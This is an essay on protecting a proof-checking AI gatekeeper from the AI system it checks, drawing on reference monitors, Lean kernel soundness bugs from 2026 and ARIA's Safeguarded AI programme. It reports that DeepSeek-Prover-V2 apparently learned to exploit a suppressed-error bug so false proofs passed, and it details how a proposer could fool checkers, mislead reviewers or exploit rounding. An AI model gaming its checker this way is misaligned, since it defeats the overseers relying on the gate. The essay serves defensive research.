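# Protecting an AI gatekeeper from tampering by the system it checks

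## What an AI gatekeeper is and what tamperproof means

An AI gatekeeper is a small trusted program that stands between an untrusted AI system and the things the system could act on, such as a valve, a network, or a store of software. The AI system, called the proposer, submits an action with a certificate, which is machine-checkable evidence, usually a formal proof, that the action is acceptable. The specification is a formal statement of what "acceptable" means, including every definition it uses, and people are responsible for it. The gatekeeper checks the certificate against the specification and releases or blocks the action.

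The idea draws on the reference monitor, a concept from military computer security in the early 1970s, and on machine-checked proofs, especially proof-carrying code. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a stated rule. The appeal for AI safety is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so nobody has to judge the proposer's motives or follow its reasoning.

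All of this depends on the gatekeeper answering correctly even though the system it checks can search for ways to make it answer wrongly. The system can do this without malice, because training that rewards it for accepted certificates rewards wrongly accepted ones just as much.

### One action, start to finish

In a simple example, an AI system runs the inlet valve of a gas tank whose pressure must never exceed 10 bar. Once a minute, it chooses the valve opening *u* for the next sixty seconds, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). Engineers have measured the plant and built a model in which the pressure rises by at most 0.1*u* bar per second. The sensor reads 7.8 bar and is accurate to 0.2 bar, so the starting pressure *p* is at most 8.0 bar.

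The proposer asks for *u* = 0.3. The gatekeeper takes the specification, fills in the requested opening and the sensor reading, and obtains the statement that the certificate has to prove:

*for every p ≤ 8.0 and every t from 0 to 60, p + 0.1 × 0.3 × t ≤ 10.*

The short proof shows that the left side is largest when *p* = 8.0 and *t* = 60, where it equals 8.0 + 1.8 = 9.8. The checker verifies that the rules allow each step of the certificate, and the gatekeeper then sets the valve to 0.3.

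If the proposer asks for 0.5 instead, the largest value is 8.0 + 3.0 = 11.0. The statement is then false and has no valid proof, so a correct checker rejects whatever the proposer sends, and the gatekeeper falls back on a safe default such as shutting the valve.

Much of the security depends on the gatekeeper writing the statement to be proved, while the proposer supplies only the proof. A proposer that could choose its own statement could prove something true but useless, such as that the pressure stays below 100 bar. The gatekeeper must also refuse any action that lacks a proof, so it will block some safe actions because the proposer failed to find a proof for them. This reduces output, but wrongly accepting a certificate can destroy the tank.

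The certificate covers only the model. If the real valve lets the pressure rise at 0.2 bar per second, the tank bursts even though the proof is valid.

### Anderson's three requirements

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers, for users who held different clearances or none. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for a panel of specialists, reported that no commercial system was fit for this. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about what it called the malicious user, who has legitimate access and can write programs that subvert the mechanism meant to contain the user. An AI proposer is in nearly the same position, because it has an authorised channel to the gatekeeper and controls what goes through it.

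Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do. The combination of hardware and software that puts this into practice had to meet three requirements:

- It must always be invoked.
- It must be tamperproof.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

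Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked covered the operating system's own programs. If designers suspend the check for some programs, he reasoned, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamperproof and small. He applied this to the HIS 635 and its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But programs called the supervisor for input or output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself was counted as the mechanism, then the mechanism ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and several teams had already broken into it.

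Anderson (1972) wrote little about tamperproofness because he thought the requirement was obvious. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* explains that if anyone can alter the mechanism, by program or by hand, nobody can guarantee its integrity or certify the system around it. "Tamperproof" therefore meant only that the mechanism could not be changed. It did not cover an unaltered mechanism that gives a wrong answer to a cleverly built request. To protect against such errors, the mechanism also had to be small, so that people could establish that it works correctly in all cases.

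That second kind of failure is a bigger concern for an AI gatekeeper than it was for Anderson. His monitor looked up in a table whether a given user could read or write a given file. A proof checker reads a long structured document that an adversary may have written and applies the rules of a logic to it, which leaves far more room for an unaltered checker to get an input wrong. People who ask today whether a gatekeeper is tamperproof usually want to know both whether the proposer can change it and whether the proposer can fool it.

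Anderson also acknowledged that the concept assumes that the system knows who its users are, that guards and locks protect the machine, that communications are secure, and that the hardware works. He thought hardware faults had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. He was judging accidental faults, so his conclusion does not carry over to an adversary who looks for faults.

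### How a proof assistant checks a proof

The obvious source of a checker is a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks proofs people write in it. Their input is fairly compact. They state definitions and a theorem, and for the proof they often call tactics, which are small programs that search for the missing steps. For the tank, a single tactic for linear arithmetic would probably complete the proof.

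The proof assistant's elaborator turns this readable source into low-level terms with nothing left out. The terms then go to the kernel, the small part that decides whether a proof is valid. Terms are built from a few kinds of piece, and a fixed rule determines what each kind proves. For example, if one piece proves "A implies B" and another proves "A", joining them proves "B". The kernel applies these rules throughout the term, without any search or guesswork, and checks that the result matches the theorem's statement.

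This division keeps the trusted part small. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that someone can prove a theorem with an arbitrarily complicated program and still trust only the kernel, because the program has to deliver its result in the kernel's language. This holds only if the user writes the proof to an export file, a plain data file of definitions and proofs, and checks that file separately. Otherwise, the user also has to trust the elaborator and the parser. In either case, the user has to trust the operating system and the hardware.

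The condition is serious for a gatekeeper. According to Lean's reference manual, tactics are Lean programs, and anyone can define a new one and use it immediately. A proof submitted as source is therefore partly a program, and elaborating it runs the proposer's code.

Definitions are the other weak point. A contributor to Lean's community forum noted in the *Zulip Chat Archive* that it doesn't matter how a proof gets through elaboration, as long as the definitions and the theorem's statement are elaborated correctly. The contributor added that one has to read the low-level terms to be completely certain of those. If the term behind the word "pressure" denotes the wrong quantity, even a flawless proof about it gives no protection.

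Mathematicians can mostly ignore the risk of tampering because they are trying to prove things that are true. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, which may include code meant only to get around the system. It recommends further precautions against deception. An AI gatekeeper should be designed from the start to handle malicious attempts.

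Comparator, a tool in Lean's package registry, is an example of a checker for that setting. A trusted person writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with a placeholder for the proof. The untrusted party supplies a solution file. A short configuration lists the theorems that must match and the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the proof may use (three in the published example). It also has an option to run a second kernel. This is the same arrangement as in the tank example, except that there is no valve.

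A soundness bug is a defect that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. The worst result is an accepted proof of False, a contradiction from which every other statement follows. Suppose the checker has accepted both P and not-P. From P it follows that "P or Q" holds for any Q. Not-P rules out P, so Q must hold. Q could be "the pressure stays below 10 bar with the valve fully open", even though the model allows 14 bar. A proposer with a proof of False can therefore produce a certificate for any action. Kernels in everyday use have had soundness bugs.

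### Checking is easier than finding

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its case for controlling AI by proof on the fact that a valid proof can be extremely hard to find but is much easier to check. A proof is a string of symbols, and an alphabet of *k* symbols allows *k*ⁿ strings of length *n*, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With two symbols and a proof 100 symbols long, there are about 10³⁰ candidates, but checking one mostly means reading its 100 symbols.

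Their example is Metamath, a language for formal proofs. They write that its verifier takes 300 lines of Python, runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, and can check any proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk later that year, Tegmark (2023) put the verifier at 350 lines, which is still short enough for one person to read in full. He compared a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize.

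The AI may write the program and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". It can be enormous, opaque and hostile, and it can use any method to find the proof. It might split a proof of length 2*n* into two halves, which replaces a search through 2²ⁿ strings with two searches through 2ⁿ, or it might use a neural network that nobody understands. The check is the same whichever method the AI uses, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people can rely on a checked proof even if the AI behind it is not aligned, meaning that it does not pursue the aims its makers intended.

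They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. The tank at *u* = 0.5 is an example. But this argument is about proofs that exist in principle, and even the shortest one may be far too long to find or store. In practice, a proof may be missing because the system is unsafe or only because the proof is too hard to find, and the gatekeeper has to refuse in both cases.

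The asymmetry itself seems solid to me as mathematics.

No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood in a consistent logic, but a program that implements the logic can accept one if the program has a soundness bug. A system strong enough to search an exponential space for valid proofs can also search it for invalid proofs that the checker accepts. Success is just as easy for the system to recognise in either case, because the checker accepts the string.

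A 350-line program has little room for flaws, but this checker also depends on a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor, each vastly more complicated than the checker itself. Metamath keeps its checker simple by requiring proofs to spell out every step. The kernels of assistants such as Lean do more of the computing themselves and are larger, so either choice of kernel size has drawbacks.

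### What ARIA asked of a gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, has backed a programme of this kind with £59 million, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes the gatekeeper as an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's behaviour and keep the agent within agreed limits.

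The design called for three adapted frontier models. One would help build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and write specifications in terms of that model. Another would search for proofs and produce certificates. The third would be trained into a controller whose behaviour is easier to prove things about. Most of this gatekeeper is therefore untrusted. A formally verified proof-checker and the world model correspond to the trusted checker in the tank example. Teams of people would audit the world model because every guarantee depends on it.

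The specifications were to be probabilistic. One might cap the chance that an AI controller injures a person who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. If verification failed, a backup policy with stronger guarantees but poorer performance would take over, much as the tank's gatekeeper shuts the valve. Dalrymple was unsure that full proofs would always be feasible, so he also allowed for a weaker kind of certificate, the record of a randomised calculation that is only approximately or eventually correct. The checker must confirm that the random numbers in such a record came from a public source, because otherwise a proposer could keep drawing numbers until it got a favourable set.

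The programme changed course in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster over the past year than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would now probably arrive without his funding. He still valued the trusted kernel, partly as a source of training feedback that an AI system would find much harder to game than ordinary tests, since a proof has to cover every case. Proofs do have this advantage over tests, but using them as feedback means training a system directly against the kernel, which can reward the system for exploiting any soundness bug.

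His successor, Ammann, wrote in the current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that £18 million originally meant for machine learning had gone to tools for modelling and verification. Cybersecurity comes first among the applications, and ARIA dropped a planned funding call for physical systems similar to the tank. The programme now aims to build a toolkit that lets many AI agents produce verified software and designs, rather than a gate that all powerful AI would have to pass through.

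The change kept the core of the architecture, in which AI does the searching and the checker "stays small and trusted". Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search grows, and she notes that any stored theorem is true only "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". For speed, she would like the checker to be close to the language model that generates the proofs, possibly on the same machine, but that placement would make it easier for a hostile proposer to tamper with the checker.

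### Four places to subvert a gatekeeper

The gatekeeper's trusted computing base is the software and hardware whose failure could make the gatekeeper give a wrong answer. An attacker has four possible targets among these components and the people who look after them.

The checker's logic comes first because everything else supports it. The rules may be inconsistent, or the code may implement consistent rules incorrectly. In either case, the proposer can exploit the flaw through the channel it already has, without changing the checker.

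The software around the checker also needs protection. It includes the parser and elaborator, the code that turns the specification and the sensor reading into a statement, and the code that carries the verdict to the valve. A perfect kernel is no use if the submitted file can change the statement before the kernel checks it, or if another program can open the valve without the checker's approval. Anderson was also concerned about the tools that build the software, and wanted compilers either certified free of hidden entrances or backed by an independent check of their output.

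People write the specification, audit the model, choose the permitted axioms and install the updates. Someone who agrees to raise the limit from 10 bar to 12 has defeated the gatekeeper without changing its code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. The manipulation could also be less obvious. Dalrymple foresaw AI "copilots" helping to write the models and specifications, and a tired reviewer could approve a slanted definition from one.

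The last thing to protect is the machine the checker runs on. A proof that the checker's program is correct assumes that the processor executes the program as written and that memory keeps what the program stores there. If a single bit flips in a stored verdict, a refusal can become a release.

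## How a searching system finds flaws in a proof checker

Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the predecessor of Lean 4, in its whole release history. People who trust a proof assistant often cite this kind of record. It suggests that the checker will rarely accept a mathematician's honest mistake, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when an AI system searches for inputs that the checker gets wrong.

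Suppose one in 10¹² ordinary proofs triggers a flaw in the checker. A community that checks a million proofs a year has about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the flaw each year, so it can expect to wait about a million years. A proposer that searches for the flaw has to build only one such proof, and the rarity of these proofs among honest ones has little bearing on how hard one is to build.

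Testing the checker on more honest proofs doesn't help much. If it gets *n* randomly drawn honest proofs right, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such proofs is below about 3/*n*. A million correct results would rule out, at that confidence, a rate above roughly three in a million. The bound never reaches zero, and it applies only to proofs drawn from the same source as the test proofs.

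Honest users may never trigger some real flaws. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes a missing check in the kernel's handling of nested data types. The elaborator does make that check, so it catches the bad term in any proof written in the normal way. Only a program that sends its declaration straight to the kernel can reach the flaw. It came to light through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers.

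Mathematicians have also usually had somebody read the argument, but this second safeguard is disappearing for the largest proofs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, covers a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's Claude model. The claimed proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and confidence in it depends on the checker's result.

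The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that anyone who uses proof assistants to secure AI should treat soundness bugs as an obvious target. It notes that the public bug tracker for Agda, another proof assistant, listed nine open and 74 closed reports of proofs of False. One reader replied that proof assistants are still much closer to robust than other systems, and that as far as he knew Lean's kernel had no known holes. He may well be right about the comparison, but almost any kernel whose maintainers respond quickly has no known holes, and de Moura's team pushed its fix one hour after the report. The absence of known holes doesn't show how many a determined search would find.

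### What the proposer has to work with

The difficulty of the search depends on the threat model, meaning what the attacker can see and do. For a gatekeeper, the relevant factors are whether the proposer has the checker's source code, whether it can test proofs on a private copy, how much it learns from a refusal, and whether its training rewards getting proofs accepted.

Suppose a proposer has a million candidate proofs, exactly one of which the checker wrongly accepts. It has no private copy of the checker, and the gatekeeper answers only yes or no. If it tries the candidates in random order, it needs 500,000 submissions on average. Limiting submissions is a real defence in this case, because at 1,000 a day the search takes an average of 500 days, and the hundreds of thousands of refusals in the log can alert the operators.

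Source code helps the proposer draw up its list of candidates. Almost all random strings fail before they reach any interesting part of the kernel. A proposer that can read the code can concentrate on features with intricate rules, on shortcuts that save computing time, and on places where one function assumes that another has already made a check. Public source code also comes with a public history of repairs, so anyone can look up the flaws in a gatekeeper that runs an old version. Keeping the code secret would remove this help, but it would also remove the outside reviewers who find and report flaws.

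A private copy of the checker makes the limit on submissions useless. At 100 checks a second, a proposer can test all million candidates in less than three hours. The gatekeeper receives only the one that succeeds, so even a limit of one submission a day would make no difference.

Detailed refusals can help a proposer find a flaw nearly as much as a private copy of the checker. Suppose there are a million candidates, each made of six parts with ten options apiece. If the gatekeeper answers only yes or no, the proposer might have to try all of them. If each refusal identifies the first part that failed, the proposer can settle the parts one at a time, with at most ten attempts for each, so 60 submissions are always enough. Real error messages don't divide a search this neatly, but they do show how far a submission got. An honest proposer needs the same messages to repair its proofs, and giving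 it a separate copy of the checker for debugging would also let it search for flaws in private.

Training can make a model routinely use an exploit that it first found only occasionally. Suppose that in 10,000 attempts at a hard problem, a model writes on average one valid proof and ten invalid proofs that the checker accepts. Training rewards both kinds equally, so it mostly reinforces the exploit. If the statement is false, only the exploit earns a reward. The model can then use the exploit on its first submission to the real gatekeeper, with no search at that stage for anyone to detect.

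Anyone can download Lean and Rocq and their source code. If a gatekeeper is built on either, it is safest to assume that the proposer has read the code and can run a copy. Preventing the proposer from running a copy would require strict isolation, and even then it may have memorized the source code during training.

### Proofs of False that AI systems have found

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, search for proofs of False in proof checkers, with hints from experts. It found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Before then, about one soundness bug a year was found in Rocq. If each of the seven proofs rests on a separate bug, the experiment found as many as would normally be found in about seven years.

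The contrast between Rocq and Lean is harder to interpret. The hints for Rocq were better, so the contrast may be due as much to the hints as to the two kernels. A proposer could also find plenty of hints in bug trackers and discussions among developers.

Lean's clean result lasted about four months. On 22 July its developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to do the same thing. The Comparator-based procedure that Lean's developers recommend for possibly dishonest proofs was not vulnerable.

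Around the end of July, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six resulting repairs. The release notes for version 4.33.0 class three of the mistakes as soundness problems and a fourth as a possible one (Lean, 2026). They describe only one of the six as a soundness bug that could also get past Comparator when it ran the official kernel alone. That bug matters most for a gatekeeper, because a proposer could exploit it just by submitting a proof.

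Selsam then reported three more ways to prove False, again found with OpenAI's internal models. Lean (2026) fixed them in version 4.33.1, released on 21 August. Two used bugs in the kernel, and the third used a memory fault in the runtime, the supporting code that the kernel runs on. According to the later notes from Lean (2026), all three required a deliberately constructed input, so a project that checks only its own ordinary code was at little risk.

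One of the kernel flaws came from a shortcut for checking whether two terms are equal after evaluation, which the kernel often has to do. Its test never accepts unequal terms, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel grouped terms that had passed the test. If A had matched B and B had matched C, it would then accept A and C as equal, even where the test alone would have rejected them.

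That "yes" was correct, but the kernel's results now depended on which tests it had already run. A crafted input exploited this to make the kernel build a faulty recursor, the rule for computing and reasoning by cases over a data type. The recursor's stated type didn't match how it computed, which allowed a proof of False. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from this mistake. The repaired kernel stores each result only for the pair of terms it tested, so the order of tests no longer affects the results.

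The other kernel flaw let some terms bypass a protection that Lean needs to stay consistent. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must stop anyone from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise, one proof could contain 0 and another 1, and their equality would give 0 = 1. Before applying this protection, the kernel checks whether it is dealing with a proposition. In some cases it could not determine this, and it skipped the protection as if the answer were "no". It now rejects such terms. The same faulty test appeared in a second file and needed the same repair. Someone with the source code can look for this kind of duplicate as soon as the first repair is public.

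With AI help, people found Hulin's bug, the Collatz bug and Selsam's six. Lean's developers fixed these eight soundness defects in releases between 22 July and 21 August. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported another flaw, in a text-handling function outside the kernel. The security firm found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

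Eight flaws in a month is a poor basis for predicting future finds, because it came from a burst of effort on code that nobody had searched this way before, and a small kernel has a limited number of mistakes. But Selsam found more flaws in August, after the repairs from his first round, so that round had not found them all. New features will also add new code, which could contain more flaws.

A partial defence is to refuse inputs unlike those that honest users send. The checker's record with honest users is then better evidence that it is reliable. Since August, Lean's kernel has by default rejected whole numbers that need more than 128 megabytes to store. The stated purpose of the limit is to keep the kernel's arithmetic within the range where the underlying number library has had plenty of use.

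### A prover that exploited its checker unasked

Selsam and Stérin were looking for flaws, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, exploited one when its task was to prove theorems. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes training the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The model breaks a theorem into smaller goals and writes the proof in Lean.

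Soon after DeepSeek-Prover V2 was released, Lean users noticed that some of its published proofs were wrong even though Lean had reported no errors. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in formal language, and two were for problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. InfoQ (2025) reported that Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, had similar doubts about the Putnam proofs.

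The cause was a suppressed error message. Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with a placeholder called *sorry*, and it normally gives a warning. The bad proofs combined a search tactic that inserts a placeholder with a step that caused a separate error about the levels of types. Zhu (2025) worked out in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* that Lean 4.9.0 suppressed errors involving this sort of placeholder because it assumed that whatever inserted the placeholder had already reported a problem, which the tactic had not done. The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem, so the theorem never reached the kernel. Lean displayed neither an error nor a warning, and it stored no theorem.

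DeepSeek seems to have relied on a program that runs Lean on a piece of text and collects the messages. If that program treats the absence of error messages as success, a theorem that doesn't exist passes. Kim Morrison, replying to Zhu, called this a user interface bug, not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the missing theorem to prove anything else. That is right about the kernel, but a gatekeeper that opened a valve whenever Lean reported no errors would still have opened it.

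Several standard precautions would also have missed the problem. The file built successfully, and a tool that rechecks stored theorems with the kernel found nothing wrong because the bad theorem had not been stored. Asking Lean which axioms the theorem used would have exposed the problem, since Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. A program for grading students' homework caught it because the program looked for each theorem by name. A gatekeeper likewise needs to confirm that the theorem it requested is present and has the right statement before it releases anything.

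Lean 4.13.0 had already fixed the version of the bug that DeepSeek's model exploited, but DeepSeek was using 4.9.0. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the current release, and the developers fixed that too.

Zhu suspected that the model found the bug by making many random attempts and then learned to reuse it. In the discussion that Rute started, another contributor expected the same from any model trained by reinforcement learning. He advised laboratories to use the safest available checker during training, even if it is somewhat slower, because correcting the model afterwards is harder. That seems right to me for a gatekeeper's proposer, because it keeps its habits from training when it submits work to the gatekeeper.

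The damage to DeepSeek's miniF2F score was probably small. Rute expected it to fall by one problem, less than a percentage point. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) later audited DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs and found that all 438 passed a check of their axioms and contained no placeholders. This is hard to reconcile with the bad proof from May 2025 unless the released set had changed or left it out. The audit also covered another prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, but its "released proofs" for miniF2F were just the problem statements with placeholders instead of proofs, so nobody could confirm its score from those files.

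*SafeVerify* is a checking tool that compares each submission with a trusted file, much as Comparator does, so it would reject a submission from which a theorem had silently disappeared. One version is adapted to DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions.

Few such cases are known. In December 2025, Rute wrote in the *Zulip Chat Archive* that AI systems had only rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look convincing, though he thought it could become more common. This offers some reassurance about the provers of 2025 but is weaker evidence about later ones, particularly since people had to read DeepSeek's bad proofs to notice them.

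### Solvers and neural-network verifiers

Many systems that could act as gatekeepers don't check proofs at all. They rely on an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a formula true. ("SMT" stands for satisfiability modulo theories, where the theories are subjects such as arithmetic.) To show that an action is safe, the gatekeeper asks the solver for a way in which it could go wrong. For the tank with the valve at 0.3, it would ask for a pressure *p* and a time *t* with

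*p ≤ 8, 0 ≤ t ≤ 60 and p + 0.03t > 10.*

If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist, the gatekeeper releases the action. A wrong "unsatisfiable" result therefore does the same harm as accepting a proof of a false statement.

Fuzzers, programs that generate many test inputs, have found such wrong answers in widely used solvers without help from a language model. A fuzzer can start from a formula with a known solution and rewrite it in ways that preserve the solution, so that any "unsatisfiable" must be wrong. It can also give the same formula to two solvers and check whether their answers differ. A proposer with a private copy of the solver could use either method.

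The remedy is to require a certificate from the solver. If the solver reports that a formula has a solution, it can give the values, and a small program can substitute them and check whether the formula holds. If it reports that there is no solution, it has to provide a proof. For the tank, that proof can be short. Multiplying *t* ≤ 60 by 0.03 gives 0.03*t* ≤ 1.8, and adding *p* ≤ 8 gives *p* + 0.03*t* ≤ 9.8, which contradicts the last condition. The certificate is the list of multipliers, and the checker only multiplies, adds and compares. A wrong answer from the solver now leads to a refusal, however complicated the solver is.

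Lean's *grind* tactic, which automates some of the same reasoning, had a bug that could make it treat two forms of the same value as different values. In one case it built a proof on this mistake, and the kernel rejected the proof, according to the Lean project. If *grind* had not produced a proof for the kernel to check, the mistake could have been accepted as a valid result.

Certificates can be very long, and they must include every simplification the solver makes as a step the checker can follow. The checker is still a program that reads an adversary's input, so it needs the same scrutiny as a kernel.

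Neural-network verifiers try to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in some range, for instance that a network controlling the tank never opens the valve beyond 0.3. Some have a further problem because they treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits.

The exact value of (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ is 1, but a computer using standard 64-bit arithmetic gets 0. The numbers it can represent just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so it rounds 1 + 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶. If the network sets the valve to 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the result of this calculation, a verifier that uses exact arithmetic finds *s* = 1 and certifies an opening of 0.3. On the real machine, *s* = 0 and the valve opens fully.

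An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such an extreme number, so the verifier could have an excellent record on ordinary networks. But a proposer can choose the network's numbers to exploit the rounding.

Verifiers that use floating-point arithmetic can also round a dangerous value down until it appears to meet the limit. They can avoid this by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down, or by producing a certificate that a checker confirms with exact fractions. Neither fix is enough if the proof describes a network with perfect arithmetic. It has to describe the calculation the machine will perform, including its rounding and the order of its operations. For the tank, a simpler option is to leave the network unverified and have the gatekeeper check each valve opening the network requests.

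## Requiring several independent checkers to agree

A gatekeeper can give each certificate to several checkers written by different people and release the action only if every checker accepts. If one checker's kernel has a soundness bug, another checker should still reject the bad proof.

De Moura argued for this arrangement in a March 2026 essay. Anyone can write a kernel, a program that checks Lean's export files, and several people have. He wrote that an attacker would need the same bug in every kernel to get a false theorem past all of them. Within five months, a false proof got past two kernels through two different bugs.

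### What agreement costs

Each added checker can only make wrong acceptances rarer, but it may also refuse some valid proofs. If three checkers each refuse 1% of valid proofs, independently of one another, all three accept a valid proof with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97, so the gatekeeper blocks about 3% of valid proofs. In the gas tank example, where the proposer makes one request a minute, the valve would shut unnecessarily about twice an hour.

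Most wrong refusals have mundane causes, such as a checker running out of memory, lacking a feature, or expecting a different version of Lean. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) describes this problem on his public site of the same name, where he runs many checkers on the same exported proofs. Three serious checkers could each pass all the tests, but not at the same time. When he updated some tests so that one checker would accept a proof, another began to decline tests.

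Newer checkers have more gaps. *kiota*, written from scratch in Rust, gave no wrong answers in one group of 97 tests but declined two, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*. One of the two was a large valid proof that it gave up on after seven minutes. A gatekeeper has to count "cannot decide" as a refusal, because otherwise a proposer could get past a checker by making it give up.

The gatekeeper also has to wait for the slowest checker. On one small test file, one checker took 12 milliseconds and another took 2.1 minutes, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*. The slower one could not keep up with a valve that needs a decision every minute.

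Two checkers can also disagree when both are safe. Lean has no complete written standard for its kernel, and Breitner said he had little to work from except the official kernel. One external checker used to accept "theorems" that did not state a proposition. Nobody could prove False this way, but the official kernel rejected them, so the checker's author added the missing test.

Operators still have to investigate such disagreements, because a certificate that one checker accepts and another refuses may be an attack. The rule can therefore help detect attacks as well as block them. But if nearly every disagreement comes from a version mismatch, operators will probably stop looking closely.

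### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the result "cheekily" when launching his company. The company uses Candle, a checker he co-authored that has its own proof of correctness. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers as issue 14576.

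The two kernels had failed for unrelated reasons. When the official kernel processes a nested data type, it generates a simpler auxiliary type and checks that. If the data type's fields never mentioned one of its parameters, the argument in that position dropped out of the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it.

Nanoda did check that position, but it mishandled projections, which are expressions that read one component of a structured value, such as the pressure from a record of pressure and temperature. A projection names the type of record it reads from, and the old nanoda did not verify that name. According to de Moura, the proof put an expression in the position the official kernel skipped, and the old nanoda checked that expression and wrongly accepted it.

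Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Anyone running the current nanoda alongside the official kernel was therefore safe by the time Kumar published, but probably not earlier in July. The official kernel's flaw dates back at least to version 4.28.0, which still accepts the bad proof in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Before nanoda was fixed, up-to-date copies of both kernels would presumably have accepted that proof too.

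It is unclear how the AI system came to combine the two bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available. If the model had read the report, publishing one checker's bug helped it deceive people who had not yet updated that checker. Otherwise, AI systems can already find and combine flaws in two checkers without that help.

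Reviewers, including Anthropic's Claude model, could see that this particular proof was a cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether, within a year, a false proof of this kind will survive both human and AI scrutiny.

### One proof against several flaws

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. Needing a second bug did make the attack harder. But the argument of his March essay was too strong, because an attacker needs one proof that exploits a flaw in each checker, and the flaws can be different.

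The attacker has to make the same bad step acceptable to both kernels. If kernel A wrongly accepts one kind of bad step and kernel B wrongly accepts another, a file containing both steps fails, because each kernel rejects the step that exploits the other's flaw.

Some flaws make it much easier to fool two checkers at once. The official kernel ignored whatever was in one position, so an attacker could put something there that exploited the other checker. The notes for the fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), warn that the nature of the bug lets a proof exploit unrelated bugs in an external checker at the same time. When checkers must agree, a skipped check can therefore be worse than a narrow miscalculation, because it gives the attacker more freedom.

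### How three checkers handled the 2026 bugs

Other Lean bugs from the same summer give some idea of how often checkers fail together. The table covers the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean as part of a project to prove the kernel correct. The numbers in the table identify bug reports or repairs.

| Bug | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
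| 14484: free variables in certain definitions | Accepted | No published result | No published result |
| 14576: unchecked argument in a nested type | Accepted | Week-old version accepted, through another bug; repaired version refuses | Had the same bug; current version refuses |
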